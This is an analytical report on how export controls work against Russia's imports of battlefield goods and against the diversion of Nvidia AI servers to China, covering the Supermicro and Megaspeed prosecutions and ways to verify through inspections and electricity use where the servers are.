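The KSE Institute began publishing its quarterly *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* in 2026 to answer this question for all 50 types of high-priority goods. In the first two issues, Risinger and colleagues combined the exports to Russia that countries report to the United Nations with data from the Chinese and Taiwanese customs services. They estimated that the countries with usable data supply 97% to 98% of Russia's imports.

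That percentage understates the importance of the missing countries, because several are suspected transit countries. The United Arab Emirates publishes no figures by product, and earlier KSE research found that about 5% of Russia's high-priority imports came from there in 2023. Thailand's records stopped in February 2025, just after its highest month ever.

On these figures, Russia's imports of high-priority goods fell by more than half in value and stayed down for a long time, even though its arms factories needed more of them. Direct exports from the countries that impose the controls almost disappeared. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75%.

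China replaced Western suppliers more fully in some products than in others. In 2025 it supplied 95% of Russia's recorded imports of static converters, which change one form of electric current into another. But in processors and controllers, and in the code for "other" integrated circuits, Hong Kong took the place of the Western suppliers. Risinger and colleagues suggested that these could still be mostly Western chips, shipped by a longer route. *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, found Western chips in shipments from mainland China too. It identified more than $1.5 billion of tier 1 goods, with brands including TI, Intel and STMicroelectronics, often sold by obscure Chinese companies.

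Before the war, most of Russia's tier 1 goods came from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. Shipments jumped to $63 million that December, which looks like stockpiling for the invasion. In the first tracker, Risinger and colleagues judged that the new flow from Hong Kong barely replaced the Dutch supply alone.

The October issue overturned that conclusion. With the transaction data included, Russia's total high-priority imports in 2023 may have equalled or exceeded their pre-war level, before declining in 2024. Tier 1, which covers microelectronics, was the only category in which KSE estimated that imports had consistently been above the pre-war level. The gap between the official and estimated figures for China was $6 billion to $7 billion, nearly all of it in tier 1. Adding Hong Kong's gap brings the total to $11 billion to $13 billion. For comparison, the Senate subcommittee's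 figure of $8.8 billion for the first ten months of 2023 is equivalent to about $10.6 billion a year.

The new estimates have weaknesses too. Transaction records from Russia have been incomplete since 2023, so later figures rely more on estimation. The gaps are measured in dollars, so some of the apparent recovery in chips may reflect higher prices. Still, it is fairly clear that reported trade understates sales to Russia, because exporters have a reason to hide those sales and little reason to invent them. The "down by more than half" figure covers only the trade that other countries report, and even the first tracker came with a warning that it was undercounting.

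With the hidden trade included, KSE now puts China's share at 50% to 70%, depending on the month. The estimate changed because Hong Kong's part is larger than the official statistics suggested.

It is also unclear how much of the Chinese supply is Chinese-made. In *Sanctions Circumvention*, a KSE presentation from June, Shkurenko (2026) divided Russia's high-priority imports by who made them and where. About 67% came from producers outside the countries that impose controls, up from 55% in 2023. Goods made in the countries that impose controls and passed on through intermediaries were 16%, down from 21%, and goods that Western companies made in factories elsewhere were 13%, down from 18%. On this account, Russia is gradually replacing Western goods instead of smuggling them. But Shkurenko noted that public trade data cannot separate Chinese products from Western ones that pass through China.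 The figures also cover bearings and machine tools as well as chips, so they do not show that Russian missile makers have found Chinese replacements for their American circuits.

### Why one tracker gives two very different mark-ups

Even if the controls do not keep chips out of Russia, they may raise the price Russia pays. Risinger and colleagues measured this as a price premium, the percentage by which Russia's price exceeds another buyer's, so a premium of 100% means Russia pays double.

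Two estimates of the premium Russia pays appear to conflict. In 2025, Russia paid China about 300% more for high-priority goods than China's other customers did. Yet for most of the war, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price across all its suppliers combined.

The two figures use different baselines. Suppose China sells a bearing to most customers for $10 and to Russia for $40. Buyers elsewhere also buy more expensive German and Japanese bearings, so the average price on the world market is $30.

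Premium over China's other customers: 40 ÷ 10 − 1 = 300%

Premium over the world price: 40 ÷ 30 − 1 = 33%

These invented prices show how one purchase can produce both results. A Russian factory may pay four times the usual Chinese price for a bearing and still pay only a third more than a German factory pays for a German one. If the Chinese bearing wears out sooner, Russia is worse off than it appears from the price difference alone.

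Russia's other suppliers lower the second figure further, because the world-price measure includes what Russia pays them. In the two largest tiers by value, they sold to Russia at a discount (tier 2) or charged almost nothing extra (tier 3.A).

Neither number measures only the mark-up for breaking sanctions. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, and Risinger and colleagues offered several innocent explanations, such as Russian companies buying better products than China's average customer or ordering in smaller quantities. The premium doubled in 2023, as Chinese sales grew, and kept rising with Russia's dependence on China. It did not jump in December 2023, when the United States first threatened foreign banks, although one might expect a jump if sellers charged mainly for legal risk.

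The tracker's method also affects the result. For each customs code and month, it divides value by number of items. It limits extreme prices and gives more weight to codes with more items, so cheap parts that sell by the million count for more than a few expensive machines. A code can also mix very different products. If Russia switched from 20-cent microcontrollers to $50 signal processors, its average price under the "processors and controllers" code would rise sharply even if no dealer had raised a price.

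### Why chips carry a smaller premium than machine tools

Among the goods Russia buys from China, premiums are smallest in tiers 1 and 2, which contain the chips and much of the other electronics. The premium on computer-controlled machine tools, in tier 4.B, settled near 300% in 2025. Russia had bought nearly all its machine tools from countries that now restrict them. Risinger and colleagues concluded that Russia has almost no alternative to Chinese machine tools and buys too few to bargain over the price. Even so, tier 4.B was the only tier in which official figures showed Russia importing more than before the controls.

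Chips are a much more competitive business. A particular TI power module is the same product whoever sells it, and many dealers in Hong Kong and Shenzhen can get it. If one dealer charged four times TI's price, another could charge double. The parts are also small and light, so a longer route adds little to the cost of each one. This competition would explain why the Russian websites in the Bloomberg investigation charged only about 40% more than TI's own shop.

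That comparison may be better evidence than the tracker's premium for chips, because it compares prices for the same part. The tracker bases its tier 1 premium on China's official export figures, which omit billions of dollars of microelectronics. If smugglers charge more for undeclared shipments than ordinary exporters charge for declared ones, the true premium is higher than the measured one.

### The Bank of Finland's price study

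The Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies (BOFIT) instead looked at how prices changed over time. Its main result, as reported by Fortune (2025), was that the median price Russia paid for sanctioned Chinese goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024. The study's comparison figure was 9%. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* described this as the rise for similar Chinese goods sold to other countries, while Fortune described it as the rise for goods from other exporting countries. Ukrinform's version is the cleaner test because only the buyer differs.

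Ball bearings show why value alone is misleading. China's exports of them to Russia rose by 76% in value from 2021 to 2024, but the quantity fell by 13%:

1.76 ÷ 0.87 = 2.02

Russia spent 76% more on fewer bearings, so each one cost about twice as much. The price of tapered roller bearings, which carry heavier loads, nearly quadrupled. Turkey also raised its prices for sanctioned goods by 25% to 55%, according to The Moscow Times. BOFIT found that higher prices accounted for much of the growth in total trade between Russia and China, from $146.9 billion in 2021 to $254 billion in 2024.

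The 87% is consistent with the 300% in KSE's tracker. If the prices Russia pays rose by 87% and other buyers' by 9%, Russia's rose by about 72% relative to theirs (1.87 ÷ 1.09 = 1.72). KSE's figure measures the whole difference in price in 2025, including any that existed before the war. The two figures also cover different goods. BOFIT concentrated on machinery and mechanical appliances, so its study is good evidence that China has raised the price of bearings and tools, but not that it has raised the price of microcontrollers.

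### Have the controls succeeded?

Studies of this trade have reached different conclusions. In the first tracker, Risinger and colleagues wrote that the controls looked like a "resounding success" in the direct sense, because Western exports to Russia had collapsed and new suppliers had not made up the loss, but that Russia was still getting controlled Western goods in large quantities. A Bruegel report that one of them, Benjamin Hilgenstock, had helped write two years earlier was gloomier. As quoted by Aris, it said Russia's imports of battlefield goods had surged since mid-2022 and reached "levels close to those prior to" the invasion. KSE's October estimate for 2023 is closer to the older report.

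Korhonen and Simola compared exports between 2018 and 2023 from 26 countries that imposed sanctions and 14 that did not. They found that Russia had replaced some, but not all, of the lost goods. In *China's Support for Russia* (2026), Deryugina and Shepotylo judged the Russian arms industry more resilient than most analysts had expected in 2022, largely because of China.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing Russia's chip imports with their pre-war level. Russia's arms production has grown enormously, so a factory that gets as many chips as in 2021 may still be short of them. Supporters of the controls can argue that Russia would have imported far more without them. But Russia's pre-war imports also supplied carmakers, telephone companies and other civilian businesses. If the government lets those businesses go without, the same total leaves more chips for missiles. Trade statistics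 can't be used to tell how many chips went to civilian and military uses.

The evidence now suggests that the controls have made chips more expensive for Russia and lengthened their route there, but have not brought imports below their pre-war level. There is stronger evidence that the controls worked for bearings, where Russia gets fewer parts for more money, and for the Indian electronics trade of 2024, where pressure on a few banks seems to have stopped a large flow of goods in weeks.

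Risinger and colleagues found little evidence that Western goods reach Russia on a large scale through its neighbours in the customs union, though this is a popular explanation. They tested whether Western exports to those neighbours rose as exports to Russia fell. Exports of network equipment did follow this pattern, with most of the increase coming from Sweden, the United States and Latvia. Exports from the Netherlands, formerly Russia's main supplier of such equipment, showed no such change.

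This test covers only goods that go directly from a Western country to a customs-union member. It would miss an American chip that a dealer in Shenzhen sold to a company in Kazakhstan. That may be why a Washington group, the Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies, reached a different view. According to The Odessa Journal, the group called Central Asia the main diversion route and reported a significant increase in 2025 in flows of capacitors, bearings and other priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. An increase is quite possible, but the claim about the main route is hard to reconcile with the size of the Chinese and Hong Kong trade. According to KSE figures cited by Euromaidan Press, Kyrgyzstan accounted for 1.1% of Russia's battlefield imports in 2023, and China and Hong Kong for 69%.

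Governments have nevertheless found it easier to act against small countries, where a surge is obvious and retaliation would do little harm. The European Union first prepared to use its power to ban exports of specific goods to a transit country against Kyrgyzstan, for machine tools. Deryugina and Shepotylo argued that the EU should press China instead, by offering access to European markets in stages if China verifiably ends its military-related supplies, and imposing penalties if it doesn't. The EU has considerable leverage because it bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025. China could retaliate by restricting the critical minerals that European industry needs, so the two economists advised building stockpiles.

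## The Supermicro case: $2.5 billion of servers sold to one intermediary

The biggest prosecution over AI chips that the United States had brought by spring 2026 concerns servers that Supermicro, of San Jose, California, sold to one customer. Prosecutors allege that the customer, a company in South-East Asia, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that most of them went on to China. Russia, by contrast, gets its chips from thousands of small dealers, so researchers have to estimate the total from trade statistics. Its high-priority imports in 2023, worth about $10.6 billion, came in roughly a million transactions.

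### The charges

The indictment, unsealed in federal court in Manhattan on March 19, 2026, charged three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, co-founded Supermicro in 1993, sat on its board and headed business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* lists three counts against each man. Conspiring to break export-control law carries up to 20 years in prison, while conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States carry up to five years each. Prosecutors charged neither Supermicro nor the intermediary, which the indictment calls Company-1.

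According to the Justice Department, Liaw and Chang dealt with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at Company-1 what to order. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its site in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A shipping company repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, which could not legally go to China without a licence. Neither the defendants nor Supermicro had one. BIS did not relax its policy on the H200 until January 2026.

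The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, cited people familiar with the matter who identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company behind much of Thailand's national AI effort. They named the Chinese internet company Alibaba as one of several final customers. American authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denied any involvement and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. Import records fit the identification, because OBON's imports of AI servers fell and rose at about the times when, according to the indictment, Supermicro paused and resumed shipments to Company-1. But these records don't show whether the servers later went to China. Company-1 is apparently not Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company at the centre of an indictment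 that PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported in December.

### One guilty plea and a trial to come

On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to the three original conspiracy counts and a fourth concerning obstruction of justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He pleaded as part of a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). His plea establishes that he conspired to send servers to China illegally, but it does not prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, or the $2.5 billion total.

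Liaw's trial was due to open on November 2, 2026, according to Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026). Patel (2026) wrote in a business blog post, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, that the trial had moved to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. Sun could therefore testify before his own sentencing, if he has agreed to. Reports about Chang conflict. The Justice Department called him a fugitive in March, Bloomberg reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty, and Constantin wrote in October that he had not appeared in court.

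Supermicro describes itself as a victim. Its chief executive wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) that the men's schemes had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team. In August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known about the schemes. Some shareholders have sued, claiming that a former chief growth officer must also have known, according to *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive’s wife knew* (Morales, 2026). The March indictment does not charge her.

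### How much reached China

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors valued the servers that went to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, at $510 million or more, about a fifth of the total. Otherwise, they wrote in the indictment only that "most" of the servers went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks AI computing power, therefore assumed that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion went there.

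Epoch AI estimated that the whole purchase contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, with the computing capacity of about 141,000 H100s. That is half of all the capacity in its list of alleged diversions. If each server held eight chips and drew 10 kilowatts, Company-1 would have needed a very large power supply to run them all:

80,000 chips ÷ 8 = 10,000 servers

10,000 servers × 10 kilowatts = 100 megawatts

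Cooling would add to this power demand, and B200 servers draw more than 10 kilowatts each. According to the indictment, Company-1 could neither store nor use the quantities it was buying. OBON, which may have been Company-1, had announced a small data centre in Bangkok in May 2024.

Company-1 had allegedly told Supermicro that it was the end user, and an end user's orders should be limited by its buildings and electricity supply. A wholesaler can buy far more servers than it could run, and one of Bloomberg's sources said that OBON had supplied some of the machines used by Siam AI, a Thai cloud company. Siam AI says it was not involved in any smuggling.

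### The warning signs

Supermicro's compliance staff did notice the orders. In the quarter to June 2024, Company-1 accounted for $99.7 million of revenue and ranked as the eleventh most profitable customer, according to the indictment as quoted in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. That was only 4% of what it would buy in all, so most of the sales probably came later. The main dates, as prosecutors allege them, are:

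| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around October 2023 | The conspiracy begins |
| October 2024 | Supermicro audits Company-1 after a rapid rise in sales, and pauses shipments |
| April 2025 | Supermicro pauses shipments again but soon lifts the hold |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million of servers go to China |
| August 2025 | Supermicro audits Company-1 again; several days later, BIS asks it to hold all shipments |
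| December 2025 | A Commerce Department officer inspects the servers supposedly in storage |
| March 2026 | Prosecutors announce the charges; the BIS hold is still in force |

The alleged scheme had therefore run for about 22 months when BIS stopped the shipments. It is unclear whether the August audit prompted the agency's request.

Texas Instruments' screeners had little reason to question a $1,500 order from a Hong Kong trader, but Supermicro's compliance team knew one customer was growing very fast and twice stopped shipments to find out more. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space.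 Prosecutors also say the defendants used encrypted messaging apps to draft false answers to the team's questions, and pressed some of its members to approve shipments.

The April 2025 hold may have been the best chance to stop the trade. The short-lived AI Diffusion Rule was about to require US permits for AI chips going to Thailand. A buyer who expected the rule had good reason to hurry, just as Russia's suppliers seem to have hurried in December 2021. If Supermicro had kept the hold for another month, it might have prevented the sale of the $510 million of servers.

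If Company-1 was in Thailand and had no Chinese parent, these sales did not need government approval in advance. In that case, Supermicro's own staff were the only check before shipment, and they worked for a company that Liaw had helped to found. The November 2026 licence requirement for Thailand adds a second check. A licensing officer would have seen the same false leases, but Liaw could not have pressed that officer to hurry.

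### Dummy servers and the limits of an inspection

The Justice Department alleges that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's products, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Supermicro's auditors came to see the servers in August 2025. According to the indictment, Company-1 paid for off-site entertainment for one of the auditors during the visit.

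Some of the same replicas were used again in December for the Commerce Department's inspection. Before it, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then put them on the replicas and their boxes. Warehouse surveillance cameras recorded them. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it may not have fooled the officer. BIS had also been holding shipments for about four months by then. The October 2024 audit is better evidence that inspections failed, because shipments later resumed.

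An auditor who compares serial numbers on boxes with numbers on an invoice learns that the right labels are in the warehouse. Checking more boxes hardly helps, because whoever can fake a hundred labels can fake ten thousand. Testing whether a few machines work would be much more informative. Suppose that half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, and an inspector chose ten at random and switched them on. The chance that all ten would be genuine is:

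0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or one in a thousand

The numbers are invented. The inspector has to choose which servers to check, since the owner could keep a few real ones near the door. A warehouse may also lack the power to start a machine that draws 10 kilowatts. If so, the inspector could open some of the servers and look for the accelerators, which would at least force smugglers to build better replicas.

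Even a perfect inspection only shows where a server is that day, and the owner could ship it to China the following week. Records that build up over months, such as electricity bills and network traffic, are harder to fake and would show whether the machines had been working. Location verification, a technical check on where a chip is, might eventually make some visits unnecessary.

An auditor could also have asked why the servers were in a warehouse at all. Accelerators lose value quickly as newer models come out, and a company earns nothing from hundreds of millions of dollars' worth left in boxes. There can be an innocent reason, such as a delay in finishing a data centre, but an auditor can easily check that by visiting the building site.

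### Few people and very large orders

Prosecutors have charged three people, and they describe a further group of Company-1 executives and brokers who took part. That is very few for $2.5 billion of goods. At $1,500 an order, the average for the large Russian distributor of Texas Instruments parts, $2.5 billion would take about 1.7 million orders:

$2,500,000,000 ÷ $1,500 = 1,670,000 orders

A buyer of thousands of scarce servers has to secure an allocation and explain where the machines will go, so an insider at the manufacturer is very useful, whereas a Hong Kong trader can buy a hundred power modules without one at Texas Instruments. Liaw was well placed to help. Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro’s co-founder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* that Liaw owned 2.6% of the company and was a close confidant of Liang. He had resigned from all his posts in 2018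 after an internal investigation related to the company's accounting, returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, about two months after the alleged conspiracy began. Supermicro had also broken export-control rules before, according to Fortune (2026).

Other cases suggest that insiders are a recurring problem. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including two Supermicro employees and one Nvidia employee, over exports of AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* described an alleged plan by outsiders to buy Supermicro servers for China, which BIS learned of in early 2024 when an anonymous tipster sent it screenshots of the buyers' emails.

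Large orders leave evidence that investigators can use later. Supermicro's invoices list what Company-1 bought, and the payments passed through banks in New York. Once investigators suspected Company-1, they could look back through two years of sales. Epoch AI argued that smuggling in general is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. BIS cut off Company-1 with one request to one manufacturer. By contrast, finding one of the Hong Kong companies that bought parts for Russia would reveal a few million dollars of trade, and its customers could order from another dealer the next day.

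That request could not bring back the servers that had already left. Their accelerators can run in a data centre for years, whereas a microcontroller in a missile works for one flight. Nvidia says it gives diverted systems no service or support and calls smuggling a "losing proposition", but if the allegations are true, Chinese customers still took half a billion dollars' worth in three weeks. The brokers who found those customers could look for another intermediary, but it would have to be a company that could plausibly order hundreds of millions of dollars of servers. There are far fewer such companies than there are electronics dealers in Hong Kong.

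## Megaspeed: accelerators imported to Malaysia and not all accounted for

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, much of it for data centres in Malaysia. Nvidia found tens of thousands of its chips at Megaspeed's sites, so Megaspeed was a more convincing customer than Supermicro's Company-1, which allegedly had nowhere to run most of what it bought. Authorities in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether the rest of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

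The suspicion rests partly on two numbers that Bloomberg reported and Epoch AI quoted. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites.

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

More than a third of the chips are therefore unaccounted for. Epoch AI valued them at about $1.7 billion and assumed that 80% were B200s, which gives them the computing capacity of about 111,000 H100s. They would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers weighing about 800 tonnes in total.

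### Where the 50,000 chips could be

A gap between two counts is not proof of smuggling. It has several possible explanations, and different evidence would support each of them.

| Explanation | Innocent or guilty | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The machines arrived after Nvidia's visit | Innocent | Delivery dates later than the count |
| They are in crates, waiting for a building to be finished | Innocent | Real servers in the crates, and a building site |
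| They are at a site Nvidia did not visit | Innocent | A lease and electricity bills for that site |
| Megaspeed returned them or sold them to a permitted buyer | Innocent | Return papers, or a buyer who can produce the machines |
| One of the counts is wrong | Innocent | Duplicate import entries, or racks converted into too few chips |
| Megaspeed shipped them to China | Guilty | Freight records, or the same serial numbers in China |
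| Megaspeed sold them to a firm that it knew would ship them to China | Guilty | Messages and payments between the two |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, late deliveries might explain 10,000 chips and storage in a warehouse another 10,000, which would still leave 30,000 unexplained. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate of Megaspeed's diversion is zero, which allows for an entirely innocent explanation.

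### What Nvidia checked

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described the company's customer checks to two House committees on December 2, 2026. Megaspeed had applied to become a customer about three years earlier, when it had no reported revenue and, according to a committee aide, had just passed to an apparent shell company. Teter agreed that Nvidia's review had found no red flags, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). A new cloud company may well have no revenue, since it needs chips before it can rent them out, but Nvidia could have asked who would pay for billions of dollars of hardware in the meantime.

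American officials were interested in Megaspeed long before Nvidia stopped selling to it. In late 2024, the Commerce Department checked on equipment already shipped to the company. In May 2025, BIS asked Nvidia for a broad set of sales records, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

Accounts differ on when Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed. The Justice and Commerce departments say Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list in June 2025, and The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026) gives the same month. Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Teter testified he was certain only of a block in October. If the block began only then, Nvidia could have kept selling for four months after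 the government believed it had stopped. Teter said Nvidia had not told the government about the block.

Teter said he told his staff to block Megaspeed because of a failed inspection. The company had told Nvidia's staff that they could not open the crates because the Malaysian government was inspecting the site. Blocking Megaspeed was sensible, since the crates could have held some of the missing chips or, as in the Supermicro case, dummy servers. Teter also acknowledged that Nvidia had not physically verified every chip at Megaspeed and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion. Even the figure of 86,000 is therefore from an inventory of equipment, not a test of each machine.

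Lawmakers have also asked whether a personal relationship affected Nvidia's judgement. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), who led Megaspeed until 2025. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law.

### The indictment of December 8

The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) that a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, conspired with Liaw and Chang, the two Supermicro men charged in March, to send Nvidia servers to China. The superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one in the same case, charges Shao with the same three conspiracy counts as the other two, Scribner reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). Prosecutors describe Chang and Shao as fugitives.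 They have not charged Megaspeed, but they allege that it "facilitates the diversion of export-controlled technology to China", as quoted in Shalev's *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

Prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged the servers' shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The alleged customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

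Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the orders allegedly worked. Supermicro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Willy Sun, the broker who has since pleaded guilty, told Liaw that Megaspeed could not become a customer because it could not pass Supermicro's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company on Shao's behalf, and texted that Megaspeed was the real buyer. In July, a month after the date the government gives for Nvidia's block, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers quickly.

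If this is true, Supermicro's staff had correctly stopped Megaspeed, and an insider bypassed them by changing the name on the order. Texas Instruments' name-based screening had the same weakness, but the Supermicro order was far larger. A thousand eight-chip servers contain 8,000 accelerators, and at $30,000 each the chips alone would cost $240 million. A seller can reasonably ask any company placing an order that size to show the building where the machines will run.

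The indictment may not explain the gap in Bloomberg's figures. Servers ordered through a Japanese company and sent on to China might never have appeared in Megaspeed's import records. In that case, their chips would not be among the 136,000, and the 50,000 would still be unexplained.

Both companies had responded to the suspicions before prosecutors unsealed the new charges. Megaspeed called itself a "legitimate and lawful business" and said it was conducting an internal inquiry. In November it also said it had cooperated with American inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

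Huang told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Huang had admitted that some Nvidia chips ended up in China. Prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part in the scheme, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

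Huang's main defence was that diversion probably happens at Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", where the company has little control. That fits the alleged Japanese order, in which the chips passed from Nvidia to Supermicro and then through at least one intermediary. The defence is weaker for the hardware Nvidia reportedly supplied directly to Megaspeed.

### How Megaspeed is linked to the Supermicro scheme

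The new indictment links Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. Prosecutors filed it under the same case number, and Liaw, Chang and Sun appear in both sets of allegations. In April 2026, before these charges, Epoch AI had judged that Megaspeed and Company-1 were probably different firms, because reports named Nvidia and the server maker Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers.

Megaspeed and Company-1 still appear to be different firms. Prosecutors allege that Megaspeed was a hidden customer behind Shao's orders, whereas Company-1 bought openly from Supermicro. But if the new allegations are right, Megaspeed also got or tried to get Supermicro servers, so the list of suppliers was incomplete. The two firms would then be separate customers of the same few people.

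Epoch AI counted the two cases separately. If Company-1 passed some of its servers to Megaspeed, and they then disappeared from Megaspeed's sites, the total would include those servers twice. Nobody has reported evidence of such a transfer.

### Why trade totals do not reveal diverted servers

Kazakhstan's surge in chip imports stood out because the country had no new industry to use the chips. Malaysia has an obvious use for its imports, since companies are building large data centres there. Its import figures would be the same whether Megaspeed had kept all 136,000 chips or sent 50,000 of them to China.

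Export figures should show the difference if exporters declare the goods honestly. But an exporter who would be refused a permit to send servers to China has good reason to declare them as something else. Customs codes help little, because AI servers can share a code with ordinary ones. Value per kilogram is more informative. The chips in an eight-accelerator H200 server cost about $240,000 and the server weighs 130 kilograms, so it is worth more than $1,800 a kilogram, well above an ordinary office server. Customs officers could use that ratio to choose which shipments to open, though this would not work if the exporter also misstated the value.

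Singapore's figures can mislead in another way. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 attributed 18% of its revenue, more than $23 billion, to customers with billing addresses in Singapore, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%. Large companies use offices in Singapore to handle invoices for equipment they install in other countries. An analyst who mistook the billing figure for imports would think Singapore had received at least nine times as much hardware as it had, and might conclude that most of it had been smuggled out again.

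Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with its machines in Malaysia, is an example. Taiwan presents the same difficulty as Hong Kong because its factories export so many servers that a diverted one would not stand out. Smugglers do not depend on these three places, however. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to send chips from California to China through Thailand.

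Customs records are much more useful for tracking a single company than a country. Bloomberg's figure of 136,000 accelerators covered one importer, so someone could go to its buildings and count them.

### Counting servers and measuring their power

Data centres are easy to find and hard to move, so an inspector can visit every large one in Malaysia. Investigators cannot check on a million microcontrollers this way, because they would have to visit every factory, repair shop and missile where one ended up.

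The simplest method is to start from the seller's records. Nvidia and the server makers know the serial numbers of the machines they shipped. Suppose an inspector picks ten of Megaspeed's at random and asks to see those machines the same day. If only 86,000 of 136,000 chips are still there, and they are spread evenly across the servers, the chance that all ten are present is:

(86,000 ÷ 136,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01, or one in a hundred

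This sample can include missing machines, unlike a sample of the machines on display. The inspector must also switch the machines on to rule out dummies, and must check the company's sites at the same time so that the owner can't move servers between them. Megaspeed's own census will be persuasive only if the lawyers start from Nvidia's shipping records, because even a careful count of the machines in the buildings would only reproduce the figure of 86,000.

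Electricity provides a second check. At 10 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, the figure used for the Supermicro case, Megaspeed's full stock would need:

136,000 ÷ 8 × 10 kilowatts = 170 megawatts

The chips that Nvidia found would need:

86,000 ÷ 8 × 10 kilowatts = about 108 megawatts

The difference of about 62 megawatts is far too large for an electricity company to miss. A site with a 108-megawatt connection cannot run all 136,000 chips at full power.

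A low electricity bill proves less, because machines draw less power when they have less work. If all 136,000 chips were present but used 63% of their full power on average, the bill would match that of 86,000 chips running at full power. The inspector could settle this by asking the operator to run every machine at once for an hour and watching the meter. That would interrupt customers' work, so a government would probably reserve it for companies already under suspicion.

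All of these methods depend on access. Nvidia could threaten to stop selling to a customer who refused to open a crate, but it could not force the customer to open it. The Malaysian authorities have search powers that no American company has there, so their investigation may matter more than anything Nvidia can do.

### What Malaysia and Singapore have done

Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country, and they must notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand. The rule covers chips that leave Malaysia, so Megaspeed did not need this permit to bring its hardware in.

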